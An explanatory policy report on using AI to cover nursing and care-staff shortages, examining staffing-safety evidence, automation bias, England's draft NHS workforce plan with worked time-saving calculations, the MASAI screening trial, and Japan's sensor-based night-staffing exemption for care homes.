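# Using AI to cover shortages of nurses and care staff: the plans and the safety evidence

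## Nursing shortages and why staffing affects patient safety

Many hospitals, care homes and clinics cannot find or afford enough nurses and care workers, and some health systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work. Software estimates which hospital patients are getting worse and alerts staff. Sensors and cameras monitor bedrooms at night. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, draft clinical notes and advise clinic workers, and other programs rank patients by urgency. Much of this is already common in American hospitals. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026), an editorial in a nursing-management journal, cites an annual American Hospital Association survey in which hospital use of predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and its use for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

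How safe this is depends first on what nurses do for patients, and on what happens to patients when a ward has fewer nurses.

### What counts as a shortage

Hospital managers who speak of a shortage usually mean unfilled posts. The *Nursing Shortage factsheet* from AACN, the association of American nursing schools, puts the vacancy rate for registered nurses in US acute care at 8.6%, down from 9.6% in 2024. *Healthcare patients aren't a priority if nurses are breaking* (Hensley, 2026) cites the same industry survey for a total of 158,600 vacant posts, or about 43 per hospital.

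Vacancy rates are an unreliable measure of staffing because they count only posts that employers have decided to fund. If a hospital deletes ten posts it could not fill, its vacancy rate falls, but its wards are as short-staffed as before. When nurses in Ontario protested in October 2026 about changes to registered-nurse positions, the province's hospitals replied in the Ontario Hospital Association's *Ontario Hospitals Must Be Able to Adapt to Meet Evolving Patient Needs* (2026) that such changes may reflect vacant posts or a new mix of professions, and should not be read as the number of nurses leaving. That is a fair point, and an improving vacancy rate should likewise not be read as a gain in nurses.

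Planners more often use "shortage" to mean too few trained people. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the usual global figures, most recently in *Nursing and midwifery* (2026). The world had 29.8 million nurses in 2023, up from 27.9 million in 2018. The shortage fell from 6.2 million in 2020 to 5.8 million in 2023, and WHO projects 4.1 million for 2030 if trends continue, about 70% of it in Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean. High-income countries have 17% of the world's people and 46% of its nurses. For health workers of every kind, however, WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* raises the projected 2030 shortage from 10 million to 11 million.

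WHO uses a low threshold for nursing shortages. It counts a country as short only if the country has fewer than 27.5 nurses per 10,000 people, the median across all countries in 2013. The global shortage of 5.8 million is the number of extra nurses those countries would need to reach that level, so it includes none of the unfilled posts in hospitals and care homes in England or Japan. When a minister or software company in a rich country cites the global shortage as a reason to automate, they are citing a figure that measures shortages in other countries.

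A country can be short of nurses and still have unemployed nurses if its budget doesn't cover the wages to hire them. According to WHO's *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025), more graduates have not meant more nurses per head in many countries, partly because populations grow faster and partly because there are too few jobs. Ghana paid for more places in nursing schools without adding public posts to match, and graduates waited years for work.

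The remaining possibility is that there are trained people and funded posts, but the people do not want the posts. Much of the American debate is about this.

### Whether the United States lacks nurses or acceptable jobs

In *Stop Saying There's a Nursing Shortage*, published in TIME in July 2026, Semuels (2026) blames bad jobs rather than a lack of trained nurses. About 7 million registered and practical nurses (practical nurses have a shorter training) hold an active American licence. In 2024 there were about 3.4 million jobs for registered nurses and 651,400 for practical nurses. That leaves nearly 3 million licences without a matching job, from which Semuels concludes that well over two million licensed nurses are not working as nurses for patients. The supply of new nurses has also grown, with 280,308 people passing the licensing examination in 2025, 34% more than in 2016.

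Subtracting employed registered nurses from licence holders overstates the reserve, though it is hard to tell by how much. There are several hundred thousand nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do much of a doctor's work. They generally keep their registered-nurse licence, but the labour statistics list them as a separate occupation, so the subtraction counts them as part of the reserve. Other licence holders teach or manage, or have retired and renew out of habit. Few people in these groups would return to a ward for better pay.

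Better evidence comes from a survey of 50,044 working hospital nurses in New York and Illinois by Karen Lasater, a nursing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues. Semuels reports that more than two thirds said after the pandemic that they had too few staff, up from 57% before it. On general medical and surgical wards, the average load rose from 5.7 patients per nurse to 6. About a third of the nurses were dissatisfied and intended to leave their employer, significantly more than before or during the pandemic. Lasater compares the profession to a leaking fuel tank and says opening more nursing schools will not fill it. Hensley, who became a nurse after nearly twenty years as a graphic designer, says nurses absorb suffering shift after shift with no time to recover, and then leave. In 2025, 324,090 nurses left their acute-care posts, though some only moved to another employer.

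Federal projections still show a shortage. HRSA (2025), the agency that projects the American health workforce, expects 3,034,360 registered nurses in 2028 and demand for 3,301,690. That supply would meet 92% of demand, leaving a gap of about 267,000. The projected supply of practical nurses would meet 83% of demand, while nurse practitioners would be in surplus at 126%. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports a similar gap of 263,870 registered nurses in 2026.

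These figures conflict less than the headlines do. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* counts roughly 5.6 million licensed registered nurses, so HRSA's supply figure of 3 million is much closer to a count of people working as nurses and cannot include everyone qualified. The number working depends on how many licence holders accept the work on offer. A projection that assumes nurses will keep leaving at today's rate will show a gap whether the cause is too few graduates or too few tolerable shifts.

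Some nurses leave for reasons unrelated to working conditions. In a 2024 survey of more than 800,000 nurses, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *National RN shortage to shrink, LPN demand to swell*, 40% planned to leave within five years, 22% to retire and 18% for other reasons, chiefly stress and burnout. Better jobs would keep few of those retiring, but some of the others. The article also reports that HRSA projects the shortage of registered nurses will shrink even with these departures.

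Wells and Park (2026) go further than Semuels and call the shortage a myth in *AI Comes for Nursing*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They are roughly right that the United States has enough licensed nurses. That does not help much on a ward with six patients to each nurse, which is short of nurses whatever the reason. In most of the countries on WHO's list, it is false that the shortage is a myth.

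This dispute over the cause of the shortage matters for AI. If a country has too few trained people and cannot train more in time, software that does some of their work may be the only help available. If trained people are staying away because the work has become unbearable, whether software helps depends on how it changes the work. A tool that saves nurses an hour of typing might bring some of them back. But if the hospital uses that hour to assign each nurse another patient, it repeats the change that drove them away.

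### The work that nobody writes down

Hospital records show much of what nurses do, such as giving drugs, changing dressings and taking blood pressure. They show much less of the watching nurses do between these tasks, or of the phone calls and reminders that keep a patient's care coordinated. Park and Newbold borrow the nursing scholar Davina Allen's description of this organising work as the "glue" of health care. People rarely count it and mostly notice it after it has failed.

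A patient's wound might, for example, begin to leak internally two days after bowel surgery. For some hours the signs are slight. She breathes a little faster, is restless, and leaves her tea. A nurse who saw her that morning notices the change, takes a full set of measurements, doubts that she is merely anxious, and rings the surgeon. The surgeon is busy, so the nurse rings again, then finds someone to take the blood sample and someone else to cover her other patients. The chart will show only one set of measurements and one call. If any of the nurse's steps is missed, treatment starts hours later, and with a spreading infection that delay can decide whether the patient lives.

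*Failure to rescue* is death after a complication that timely recognition and treatment might have reversed. It has an advantage over the death rate as a measure of nursing because complications depend heavily on how ill the patient was and how the operation went, while rescue depends more on who was watching the patient afterwards. *Missed care* is necessary nursing care left undone or delayed, usually for lack of time. It rises with workload, and Park and Newbold recommend tracking it as an early sign, since staff will skip measurements and conversations for some time before a patient dies as a result.

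The usual measure of a nurse's workload is the *nurse-to-patient ratio*, the number of patients each nurse on a shift is responsible for. California is one of the few American states that cap it by law, at four patients per nurse in emergency departments and two in labour and delivery. A nurse who divides each hour evenly can give each of six patients ten minutes, or each of four patients fifteen. The rise from 5.7 to 6 in Lasater's survey reduces each patient's share by about six minutes over a twelve-hour shift. Even this small loss matters because it comes mostly from watching patients, which, unlike medicines and paperwork, has no fixed times.

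A ratio also doesn't show how much other work nurses have or how much help they get. Ariana Lucio, a nurse in El Paso and a union member who has protested about staffing there, told Semuels that her hospital had eliminated the unit clerk, who answered phones, stocked supplies and handled paperwork, and that nurses now do this work. She said the charge nurse, who runs the unit, used to have no patients and could help nurses who were struggling, but now has patients too. Both changes could happen without altering the official number of patients per nurse on Lucio's ward.

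Park and Newbold find that nurse-to-patient ratios also limit how many patients one person's error can affect. When each nurse has four patients, a mistake by one tired or misinformed nurse affects four people, and a colleague or the next shift may catch it. This reasoning works because human errors are largely independent, so the nurse in the next bay is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night.

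### What the studies of staffing and deaths can establish

Researchers have repeatedly linked low staffing to patient harm. *Low Interest Among Young People in Becoming Nurses in Greece* summarizes this research as showing that patients on understaffed units face a substantially higher risk of death and readmission, stay longer, and have more pressure injuries and hospital infections. Nearly all of the evidence is observational, meaning that researchers compared hospitals or wards as they found them. Linda Aiken, the best-known researcher in the field, said in a 2018 interview, which Park and Newbold quote, that there had been no trials.

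Randomised trials of nurse staffing face both ethical and practical obstacles. No ethics committee would let researchers remove nurses from wards to measure the effect on deaths. Adding nurses to randomly chosen wards would be acceptable, but because few patients die, the trial would have to be very large. If 2% of patients die under normal staffing and extra nurses would reduce that to 1.8%, the standard formula for comparing two proportions (80% power, 5% significance) requires roughly 75,000 patients in each arm. The real number would be larger, because the trial would have to assign whole wards or hospitals, and patients in the same one share surgeons and working practices, so their outcomes are not independent. The trial would also need funding for the extra nurses.

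Researchers compare hospitals with different staffing levels. Suppose that in one hospital each nurse has five patients and 18 in every 1,000 patients die, while in another each nurse has eight and 24 in every 1,000 die. Nursing may explain the difference, but the better-staffed hospital may also be richer, with newer scanners and a senior doctor on site at night. Statisticians can adjust only for what the records contain, such as age, diagnosis and hospital size. This problem is called endogeneity, and the review that informed England's national guideline on safe staffing listed it as an unresolved threat to interpreting the association as cause and effect. The bias can also run the other way, because managers send extra nurses to the wards with the sickest patients. Higher staffing can then coincide with more deaths, and a study that doesn't account for how sick the patients are will understate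 the benefit of the extra nurses.

Some study designs deal with part of this problem. Researchers can follow hospitals before and after a ratio law takes effect, alongside hospitals that the law does not cover. This removes the effect of anything fixed about a hospital, such as its wealth or location, but not the effect of other reforms that arrive in the same year. Researchers can also follow a single ward day by day and compare patients who were exposed to understaffed shifts with patients who were not. The building and the surgeons are then the same for both groups, but other factors can still make a day both understaffed and dangerous. For example, a winter virus can send nurses home sick and fill the beds with frailer people.

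The strength of the link between staffing and patient safety varies by setting. A review commissioned by NHS England, the body that runs the English health service, accepted the evidence for acute hospitals but found the evidence for mental health care too weak to establish any relationship between staffing and outcomes. In preliminary work on American administrative data from before AI was widely used, one of the two editorialists found no significant relationship, and the estimate within agencies depended on a handful of observations. Park and Newbold nonetheless credit minimum staffing ratios with saving lives on three continents, and they want researchers to test the acute-hospital findings under new conditions rather than discard them. That seems the right weight to give the findings. The association in acute hospitals has a plausible mechanism, since with more nurses, problems are more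 likely to be noticed and treated. But a planner could not reliably use it to estimate how many deaths a given change in nurse numbers would cause or prevent on a ward unlike those studied.

Meeting a recommended ratio does not prove that a ward has enough staff. In a survey of 122 acute hospitals in the United Kingdom, cited by Park and Newbold, 81.9% of wards met the recommended number of nurses per bed during the day, yet the hospitals together were 4,128 hours short of the 35,698 hours of direct nursing their patients needed, or nearly 12%. The Ontario Hospital Association argues that hospitals should be free to vary their staff mix, because patients' needs change daily and a fixed formula cannot allow for a team's experience or new ways of delivering care. The UK figures support the view that such formulas are crude, but in those hospitals meeting the formula hid a shortage of nursing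 hours, which more freedom to staff below it would not have fixed.

In every study of staffing so far, the alternative to a nurse was a cheaper member of staff or nobody. Predicting what happens when AI takes over part of the job therefore means extrapolating beyond the data, and better statistics cannot change that. Aiken said in the same interview that every technology hospitals had introduced, including electronic records, had increased the need for nurses, and that she could not name one that saved them time. Park and Newbold concede that the same may happen with AI, and that the new systems may need as much of nurses' attention as the old ones.

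### Substitution, assistance and misplaced trust

Hospital announcements often use the same name for two different arrangements. In *substitution*, AI does work that staff would otherwise do, so that managers plan or use fewer staff hours. In *assistance*, AI informs or speeds up a member of staff who still does the work and makes the decision. The same software can be used either way. For example, a program that estimates each patient's risk assists a nurse who still makes rounds, but it substitutes for some of the nurse's work if the hospital cuts rounds because the program is running.

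AI meant to assist nurses can end up replacing some of their work without anyone deciding that it should. Park and Newbold point out that hospitals buy note-writing modules and remote monitoring contracts as information technology, and few workforce statistics record what share of nursing work machines now perform. Two wards can therefore report the same staffing ratio while their nurses do quite different jobs. Wells and Park illustrate how this affects nurses with a fictional night shift based on the experiences of real nurses. While their nurse, Susan, is checking one patient, a remote nurse interrupts to send her to another who might fall. Later she corrects AI-written summaries of a third patient's chart. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Each may be of some use, but checking them has become part of her workload.

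People also make predictable mistakes when checking. *Automation complacency* means watching less closely because you believe a machine is monitoring. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. They lead to what psychologists call errors of omission and errors of commission.

The first problem is omission, or missed care. The woman with the leaking bowel is on a ward with an *early-warning system*, software that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration and alerts staff. The software relies on measurements that staff enter, but the ward was short-staffed and someone skipped a round, so her last recorded breathing rate is six hours old. No alert sounds. Her nurse, who has seven other patients, takes the silence as reassurance and puts off checking on her, and the leak continues. Missed care and complacency reinforce each other here,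 which is one reason to doubt that such a system can make up for absent nurses.

As an example of an error of commission, suppose the software flags sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a man who is breathless because his heart is failing. The nurse has noticed that his ankles are swollen and he has no fever. Because of the alert, the team starts the sepsis routine, which includes a large volume of fluid by drip, and the fluid makes his heart failure worse. The swollen ankles and lack of fever were evidence against the alert, but to act on them staff needed a few minutes to think and the confidence to overrule the software, both of which are scarcer on a short-staffed ward.

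Park and Newbold suggest that where software acts without review at each step, one misjudgement could reach every patient it covers at once, even if the software is more reliable than any single nurse. This is a hypothesis about a risk that nobody has yet observed in nursing at scale. They say it would be refuted if harmful events were as scattered across patients and shifts on automated wards as on comparable wards without such systems. That evidence will be harder to collect when the software fails to act than when it acts wrongly. A wrong alert leaves a timed log entry, but an alert that never sounded leaves none, so investigators will find it only if they start from the patients who died and work backwards.

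## England's draft plan to hire fewer nurses and use more AI

The National Health Service (NHS) in England employs about 1.5 million people, and a national workforce plan guides how many nurses and doctors it trains. The existing plan, from 2023, promised a large increase. Ministers have since drafted a replacement with much less growth, partly because they expect AI to save staff time. Planners who assume these savings will arrive can fund fewer nursing posts now, years before any ward has the software.

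### From 170,000 more nurses to 50,000

NHS England published its *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* in June 2023, when local services were reporting more than 112,000 vacancies. The plan would almost double training places for adult nurses by 2031. According to NHS England's *Record recruitment and reform to boost patient care* (2023), the extra places and better retention could mean at least 170,000 more nurses by 2036/37, as well as 60,000 more doctors. NHS England also promised to refresh the plan at least every two years, because technology would change what staff do.

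*Plan B*, a long read by Rolewicz (2025) for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, counts overambitious growth targets among the lessons of the 2023 plan. The Labour government that took office in 2024 complained that the plan favoured hospitals. Ministers pointed out in *Government to tackle NHS workforce crisis with refreshed plan* that it would have raised the number of hospital consultants by 49% and of fully qualified GPs by only 4%. They have also rejected its aim of a 60% larger NHS workforce by 2037 as unworkable, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs.

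The UK government's *Fit for the future*, a ten-year health plan for England published in July 2025, says that the NHS will have fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan projected. It also promises to make AI "every nurse's and doctor's trusted assistant" and to spread the use of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The health plan therefore includes both assistance, such as helping nurses with their notes, and substitution, which means planning for fewer nurses because of that help. A critic quoted by Pulse called it "a large bet on technology and automation" and warned of an even larger staffing crisis if the bet failed.

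The health plan left staff numbers to a new workforce plan, which was due in 2025 but had not been published by the end of that year. The UK government's *Impact statement* (2026), published in January to explain the health plan's likely effects, still listed the workforce plan as due in 2025.

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on a leaked draft plan, apparently drawn up by Wes Streeting, who had just resigned as health secretary. According to pharmaphorum's summary of the report, *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, the draft would let total staff numbers grow by 1.1% to 2% a year, instead of the 2.6% to 2.9% in the 2023 plan. Starting from 1.5 million staff, the NHS would have between 110,000 and 320,000 fewer people after ten years than under the 2023 plan's rates. The draft also reportedly proposed that AI could "completely substitute" for some roles, but the examples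 in the press, such as framing a consultation or highlighting a patient's risk level, describe AI helping clinicians rather than replacing them.

The figure for nurses comes from the Royal College of Nursing (RCN), the main nursing union and professional body. Its *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026) contrasts an increase of 170,000 to 190,000 nurses in the 2023 plan with 50,000 in the new proposals. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the cut. The RCN says the earlier increase was spread over a decade, but NHS England's 170,000 ran to 2036/37, about fifteen years from the plan's 2021/22 baseline, or a little over 11,000 nurses a year. If the 50,000 covers ten years, the new pace is 5,000 a year, which cuts annual growth by more than half, rather than by the roughly 70% found by comparing the totals.

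Six organisations, including the RCN and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, wrote to the new health secretary, James Murray, in June to ask for a pause. Meanwhile, the technology programme went ahead. *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane, 2026) reports that in July the NHS announced a major rollout of AI tools within a £10 billion programme, including AI note-taking and a single shared record for each patient. In the Budget of 28 October, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) quotes his stated purpose, "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin", but also describes the review as part of a digital overhaul of government meant to reduce spending.

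The final workforce plan had still not come out by early December. PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026), published on 3 December, describes it as "now expected in the new year". Its numbers may differ from the leaked ones because the draft has passed to a new health secretary and met organised opposition.

### The government's case

Ministers believe that adding staff and money no longer improves care. Their health plan says that in 2010 the country spent less on health than the average for rich countries and got better results than average, but now spends the average and gets worse results. The NHS takes 38% of the government's day-to-day spending, a share heading for 40%. The leaked draft reportedly called the existing recruitment targets "a path to financial ruin" and said that a 50% increase in doctors over a decade had not improved access,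 patients' experience or outcomes.

Official productivity figures support part of this. NHS productivity, roughly the amount of care delivered for the staff and money used, fell by more than 20% in the first year of the pandemic. In 2024–25 hospital productivity was still about 8% below its pre-pandemic level. Ministers have set a target of 2% improvement a year for three years, and they see cutting paperwork as an obvious way to meet it. Patients gain nothing when a nurse has to log in to several systems and type the same history into each. The draft also relies on moving care from hospitals to clinics and homes, so AI does not have to account for the whole reduction in planned staff.

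The productivity gap is real, but it is weak evidence that the NHS needs fewer nurses. Hospitals deliver less care per employee when staff spend too much time on paperwork, but also when beds are full of patients who have nowhere else to go, or when patients are sicker and take longer to treat. AI that drafts notes helps mainly with the paperwork. The ten-year comparison covers doctors, whose numbers rose much faster than the beds and operating theatres available to them. Output measures are also a poor guide to nursing. A nurse who notices a leaking bowel early may prevent a second operation, which would reduce the number of operations the hospital is credited with.

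The argument about money is stronger. A plan to train people is of little use without a budget to employ them, as Ghana's unemployed nurses found. If England cannot afford 170,000 more nurses, it is more honest to publish a smaller plan than a large one that nobody will fund. That would be true without AI, but ministers would then have to tell patients to expect less nursing than the 2023 plan promised. With AI, ministers can promise the same care from fewer people, but that promise depends on whether the savings are real.

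### The objections of the BMA and RCN

Within days of the leak, the BMA's workforce lead, Amit Kochhar, accepted that AI can help doctors but denied that it can replace them: "A chat bot cannot look after a patient" (*NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI*, 2026). He added that some NHS institutions still struggle with decades-old technology, and that the country has 3.4 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 4.6 in Germany. In a survey by the doctors' regulator, 72% of respondents named inadequate staffing as a barrier to good care.

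The point about old technology is more useful for judging the plan. AI could take over part of a job without being able to do all of it, so its inability to look after a patient alone doesn't settle how many staff a hospital needs. But a hospital whose computers take ten minutes to start will get little from an AI assistant, however good the model is. This problem isn't unique to the NHS. The NHS Productivity Commission's *From diagnosis to delivery* describes technology as a big opportunity that most organisations across the economy find difficult to use.

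The June letter is more measured than the press statements around it. The six bodies, which represent more than a million staff, objected that the plan's assumptions about AI "risk overstating near-term productivity gains without sufficient evidence or safeguards", but they did not claim that AI is useless. They asked for a fully funded plan, with modelling detailed enough to show its cost, and for safeguards for any new AI tools. Nicola Ranger, who leads the RCN, also said that AI is probably valuable for administration and for diagnosing some conditions.

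In the letter, the six bodies demand that planners analyse present shortfalls rather than assume that the current workforce is the one the NHS needs. Their concern is plausible. In the survey of 122 British hospitals cited by Park and Newbold, patients got nearly 12% fewer hours of direct nursing than they needed. That is about an hour and a half of undone work per nurse in each twelve-hour shift. A tool that saved each nurse half an hour would make up a third of the shortfall, and no nurses could be spared. If planners start from today's staffing and subtract the time that AI saves, their plan will not provide enough nurses for the care that is already being missed.

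Unions of doctors and nurses have an obvious interest in plans that employ more doctors and nurses, and they were reacting to a press report of a draft. But some of their evidence is hard to dismiss as self-interest. The NHS in England gained only 1,200 staff in the year to March 2026, the smallest rise in thirteen years, according to the RCN's analysis of official figures. Even the lowest growth rate in the leaked draft, 1.1%, would add more than 16,000 a year. The number of people aged 75 and over will rise by an estimated 1.1 million, or 19%, between 2026 and 2036. In an RCN survey of 13,000 nurses, 22% reported that staffing on shift was so low that patients were at high risk of harm. Nurses who are worried about staffing are more likely to answer such a survey, so it is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact extent.

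*Securing the NHS workforce for the future*, from the King's Fund think tank, takes a position between the two sides. It treats a smaller workforce as a valid choice for a government, provided that evidence supports the government's assumptions about productivity. That seems right, and it would also apply to a plan for more nurses. But training too few nurses is harder to correct than training too many. England can correct a surplus by reducing intakes, although some graduates will struggle to find work. If there are too few nurses and the AI disappoints, training more will take at least the three years of the degree, and longer once you count the time to open places and find teachers. Ministers also want to bring international recruitment below 10% by 2035, which would close off the quickest way to fill a gap.

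### What the government has assumed about AI

The government has published no modelling for the new workforce plan. The closest document is the January impact statement for the wider health plan, in which officials wrote that a full assessment of costs and benefits was not yet feasible. The statement's chapters on digital technology, workforce and innovation explain why officials expect savings but do not estimate how many posts AI might save.

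The impact statement's broadest claim is that NHS trusts raised their activity by around 26% while their workforce grew by only about 8%, partly because of diagnostic technologies, and that AI could continue or speed up this trend. That would be an increase of about 17% in activity per member of staff. The figures come from monthly statistics on diagnostic tests and waiting times, which provide little information about wards. They also can't be used to separate the effect of AI from that of new scanners or longer opening hours. The impact statement reports that overall hospital productivity is still below its pre-pandemic level.

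Most of the other evidence is also about medical images. Officials expect AI to reduce the time it takes to report CT scans, and cite a hospital trust's 2019 news item about lung patients in Lincolnshire. On the advice of clinicians who had piloted such tools, they estimate that AI could deliver a further 555,000 X-ray reports and 80,000 CT reports a year if the whole NHS used it. Those clinicians know the work, but the estimate may be too high because enthusiasts tend to run pilots, and a national rollout would also include less enthusiastic staff.

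The evidence is weaker for AI that handles conversation and text, which is closer to what nurses would use. The impact statement mentions interim results from London pilots, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, in which AI note-taking reduced administrative work and shortened appointments. It gives no numbers and cites a consultancy's web article as its source. One of the few examples involving nurses, using AI to arrange a community nurse's schedule, comes from a 2018 think-tank study.

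Officials wrote that if AI note-taking and generative AI have "only a modest impact", the tools will improve efficiency but won't be enough to transform how patients are treated. They warned that upfront costs could slow uptake, that there may be too few skilled digital staff as local health bodies cut jobs, and that automation bias could lead staff to rely too much on AI and lose skills. Their remedy is training. Staff asked for protected time for it, which has to come out of the same shifts that AI is supposed to shorten.

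New medical technology has usually made health care more expensive, as the impact statement acknowledges. It cites a review in which most studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in health spending to technological progress. Much of that money was spent on treatments that did not exist before, and software for paperwork may affect spending differently. But estimates of the time software saves can be very imprecise. Researchers at Queen's University Belfast put the savings from a shared patient record in London at between £7.9 million and £44.4 million over three years.

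The Treasury has been less cautious. In its *Efficiency delivery plans*, the UK government counts on net NHS productivity gains of £2.8 billion in 2026–27, £5.7 billion in 2027–28 and £8.95 billion in 2028–29. These total about £17 billion, the figure that ITPro's *NHS set for huge tech investment boost in latest spending review* reported in 2025, along with a promise to put all of it back into patient care. AI is only one of the expected sources, but the government had already built three years of gains into its budgets when Healey announced a review of productivity and AI in October 2026.

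### From minutes saved to nursing posts

If a supplier reports that its AI saves each nurse 30 minutes per twelve-hour shift, the reported saving is about 4.17% of nurses' working time. Using 350,000 as a round figure for full-time nurses in the NHS in England, that is equivalent to about 14,600 posts. Holidays and sick leave don't affect the result, because the AI saves the same share of whatever time nurses work. The 30 minutes is only an illustration, and the measured savings from AI scribes differ between studies.

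The sum makes three generous assumptions. It treats every nurse as using the tool on every shift, nobody as spending time checking what the AI produces, and every saved minute as time for which the hospital no longer needs a nurse. Less generous assumptions reduce the total quickly:

| Assumption | Calculation | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| Every nurse saves 30 minutes per shift | 350,000 × 30/720 | 14,600 |
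| Nurses use the tool on only 60% of shifts | 14,600 × 0.6 | 8,750 |
| Checking and correcting takes 10 of the 30 minutes | 8,750 × 20/30 | 5,800 |
| Hospitals can pool only half the remaining time | 5,800 × 0.5 | 2,900 |

Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The final figure is a fifth of the first, with the same software and the same supplier's claim. The total would be 17,500 posts if a better tool saved 60 minutes, needed 10 minutes of checking and was used on 90% of shifts, and hospitals could pool four fifths of the time. It would be about 240 posts for the whole of England if the tool saved 30 minutes but needed 25 minutes of checking, nurses used it on 40% of shifts and hospitals could pool a quarter of the time. It would be negative if checking took longer than the work the tool replaced.

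Planners most easily overlook the assumption that small time savings can be pooled to replace a nurse. Imagine a ward with 30 patients and five nurses, each caring for six patients on a 12-hour shift. After time spent checking its output, the AI saves each nurse 20 minutes per shift, in pieces of two or three minutes between other tasks. The ward gains 100 minutes in total, about a seventh of one nurse's shift. If the manager removes one nurse anyway, the ward loses 720 minutes of work. Even with the time the AI saves, the other four nurses each have seven or eight patients and more than two and a half hours of extra work, some of which will go undone. To remove one nurse without this loss, the AI would have to save each of the five nurses 144 minutes per shift, in a form that let the other four take over the fifth nurse's patients.

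Saved time is easier to combine and reuse when work is divided into visits or appointments. A community nurse who finishes her notes half an hour sooner may be able to visit another patient, and a clinic can add an appointment. On a ward, patients need someone nearby all the time, and two minutes saved in the morning can't be used to help a patient who falls at midnight.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how much time AI would have to save to make up for the reported cut. At the 2023 plan's pace, the NHS would add about 113,000 nurses in ten years, some 63,000 more than the 50,000 in the draft. For the smaller workforce to do the same work, AI would have to save about 98 minutes per twelve-hour shift, assuming that every nurse used it, no time went on checking its output and hospitals could pool all the time saved. If nurses used it on 60% of shifts and hospitals could pool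 half the time saved, it would have to save nearly five and a half hours on each shift when it was used. Less hospital care would reduce the time AI has to save, and a backlog of missed care would increase it. The draft may combine these in a way that works, but only published modelling could show that.

Ministers also cannot count the same saved time towards both more care and fewer nurses. In the health plan, and again in the Budget, they promised that AI would give staff more time with patients. If staff use the saved time that way, patients get more care and the number of nurses stays the same. If ministers instead use it to justify hiring fewer nurses, the remaining nurses get no more time with each patient. A plan could split the saved time between the two, but it would have to state the split.

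### MASAI, a trial of substitution in breast screening

The evidence for substitution is much better in one narrow job, reading mammograms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast screening image. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this routine or to one in which AI first scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, so a person still looked at every image, but radiologists' readings fell by about 44%. The AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that readers missed. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial increase. Image reading suits substitution unusually well because images wait in a queue, which makes the saved readings easy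 to pool, and because missed cancers are usually diagnosed later. A comparable nursing trial would randomly assign whole wards to lower staffing with AI or to usual staffing, then count missed care and deaths after treatable complications.

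## Japan's rule that lets care homes with sensors use fewer staff

England's draft plan assumes that technology will let the NHS manage with fewer nurses. Japan has already changed its staffing rules on that basis, and now lets care homes with enough monitoring equipment run with fewer staff. The rules let equipment substitute for staff, although much of that equipment is not AI. To qualify under the night rules, a home needs only sensors that detect a resident leaving bed and alert a worker's phone.

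Japan expects to need about 570,000 more care workers by 2040, while its working-age population shrinks. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare wrote in *介護現場の生産性向上に関するダッシュボードについて* (2025), a briefing on care productivity, that homes may eventually have to operate with fewer staff than now. The broadest staffing exemption originated in a proposal that the care company SOMPO Care made to the government's deregulation council in December 2021, according to the Cabinet Office's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023).

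### Fewer staff at night

Homes funded by Japan's public long-term care insurance must generally have at least one nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. This 3:1 minimum counts all the nurses and care workers a home employs, converted to full-time posts, rather than those on shift at one time. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A home with 60 residents and the minimum 20 staff therefore has fewer than five on duty on average, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

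Special nursing homes, which house older people who need daily care, also have a minimum for the night. The ministry first relaxed a bonus for homes that exceeded it. Under a 2018 change, described in the ministry's *介護ロボットの活用の促進*, a home with sensors for 15% of its residents could earn the bonus with 0.9 of an extra night worker instead of one. In 2021 the ministry lowered the minimum itself for conventional homes, those not divided into small household-like units. Its outline of that revision, *令和３年度介護報酬改定の概要*, gives these figures:

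| Residents | Ordinary night minimum | Minimum with sensors | Always present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 26–60 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 61–80 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 81–100 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Each further 25 or part of 25 | 1 more | 0.8 more | 2 |

For example, a home with 60 residents might have a 16-hour night period, from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. The ordinary rule requires two workers throughout, or 32 staff hours. The exemption lowers this to 1.6 × 16, or 25.6 hours. One worker must always be present, which takes 16 hours, and a second worker covers the other 9.6. One worker may therefore be alone with the 60 residents for up to 6.4 hours, most likely in the middle of the night.

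With sensors, that worker can see who is getting up without walking from room to room. But sensors can't lift a resident who has fallen, and if two residents need help at once, one has to wait. The exemption leaves the home's overall minimum of 20 staff unchanged. A home already at that minimum would have to move the hours it saves to the daytime, while a home above it could cut them.

To qualify, a home must put a sensor at every bed and give all night staff headsets or similar devices. The ministry added conditions in a March 2021 notice, *「厚生労働大臣が定める夜勤を行う職員の勤務条件に関する基準」のテクノロジーを導入する場合の夜間の人員配置基準における留意点について*. A committee that includes night workers must oversee a trial of at least three months and review accidents and near misses linked to the sensors. Homes must keep night rounds for residents who need them, check the equipment for faults, and arrange for emergency staff who can arrive within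 about 30 minutes. After the trial, the committee must meet at least every three months.

These are sensible precautions against automation complacency, but the trial has a weakness. The home must keep to the ordinary minimum for night staffing during the trial. It can learn whether the sensors work and whether staff like them, but it can't learn how one worker copes alone at night until after it has filed for the exemption.

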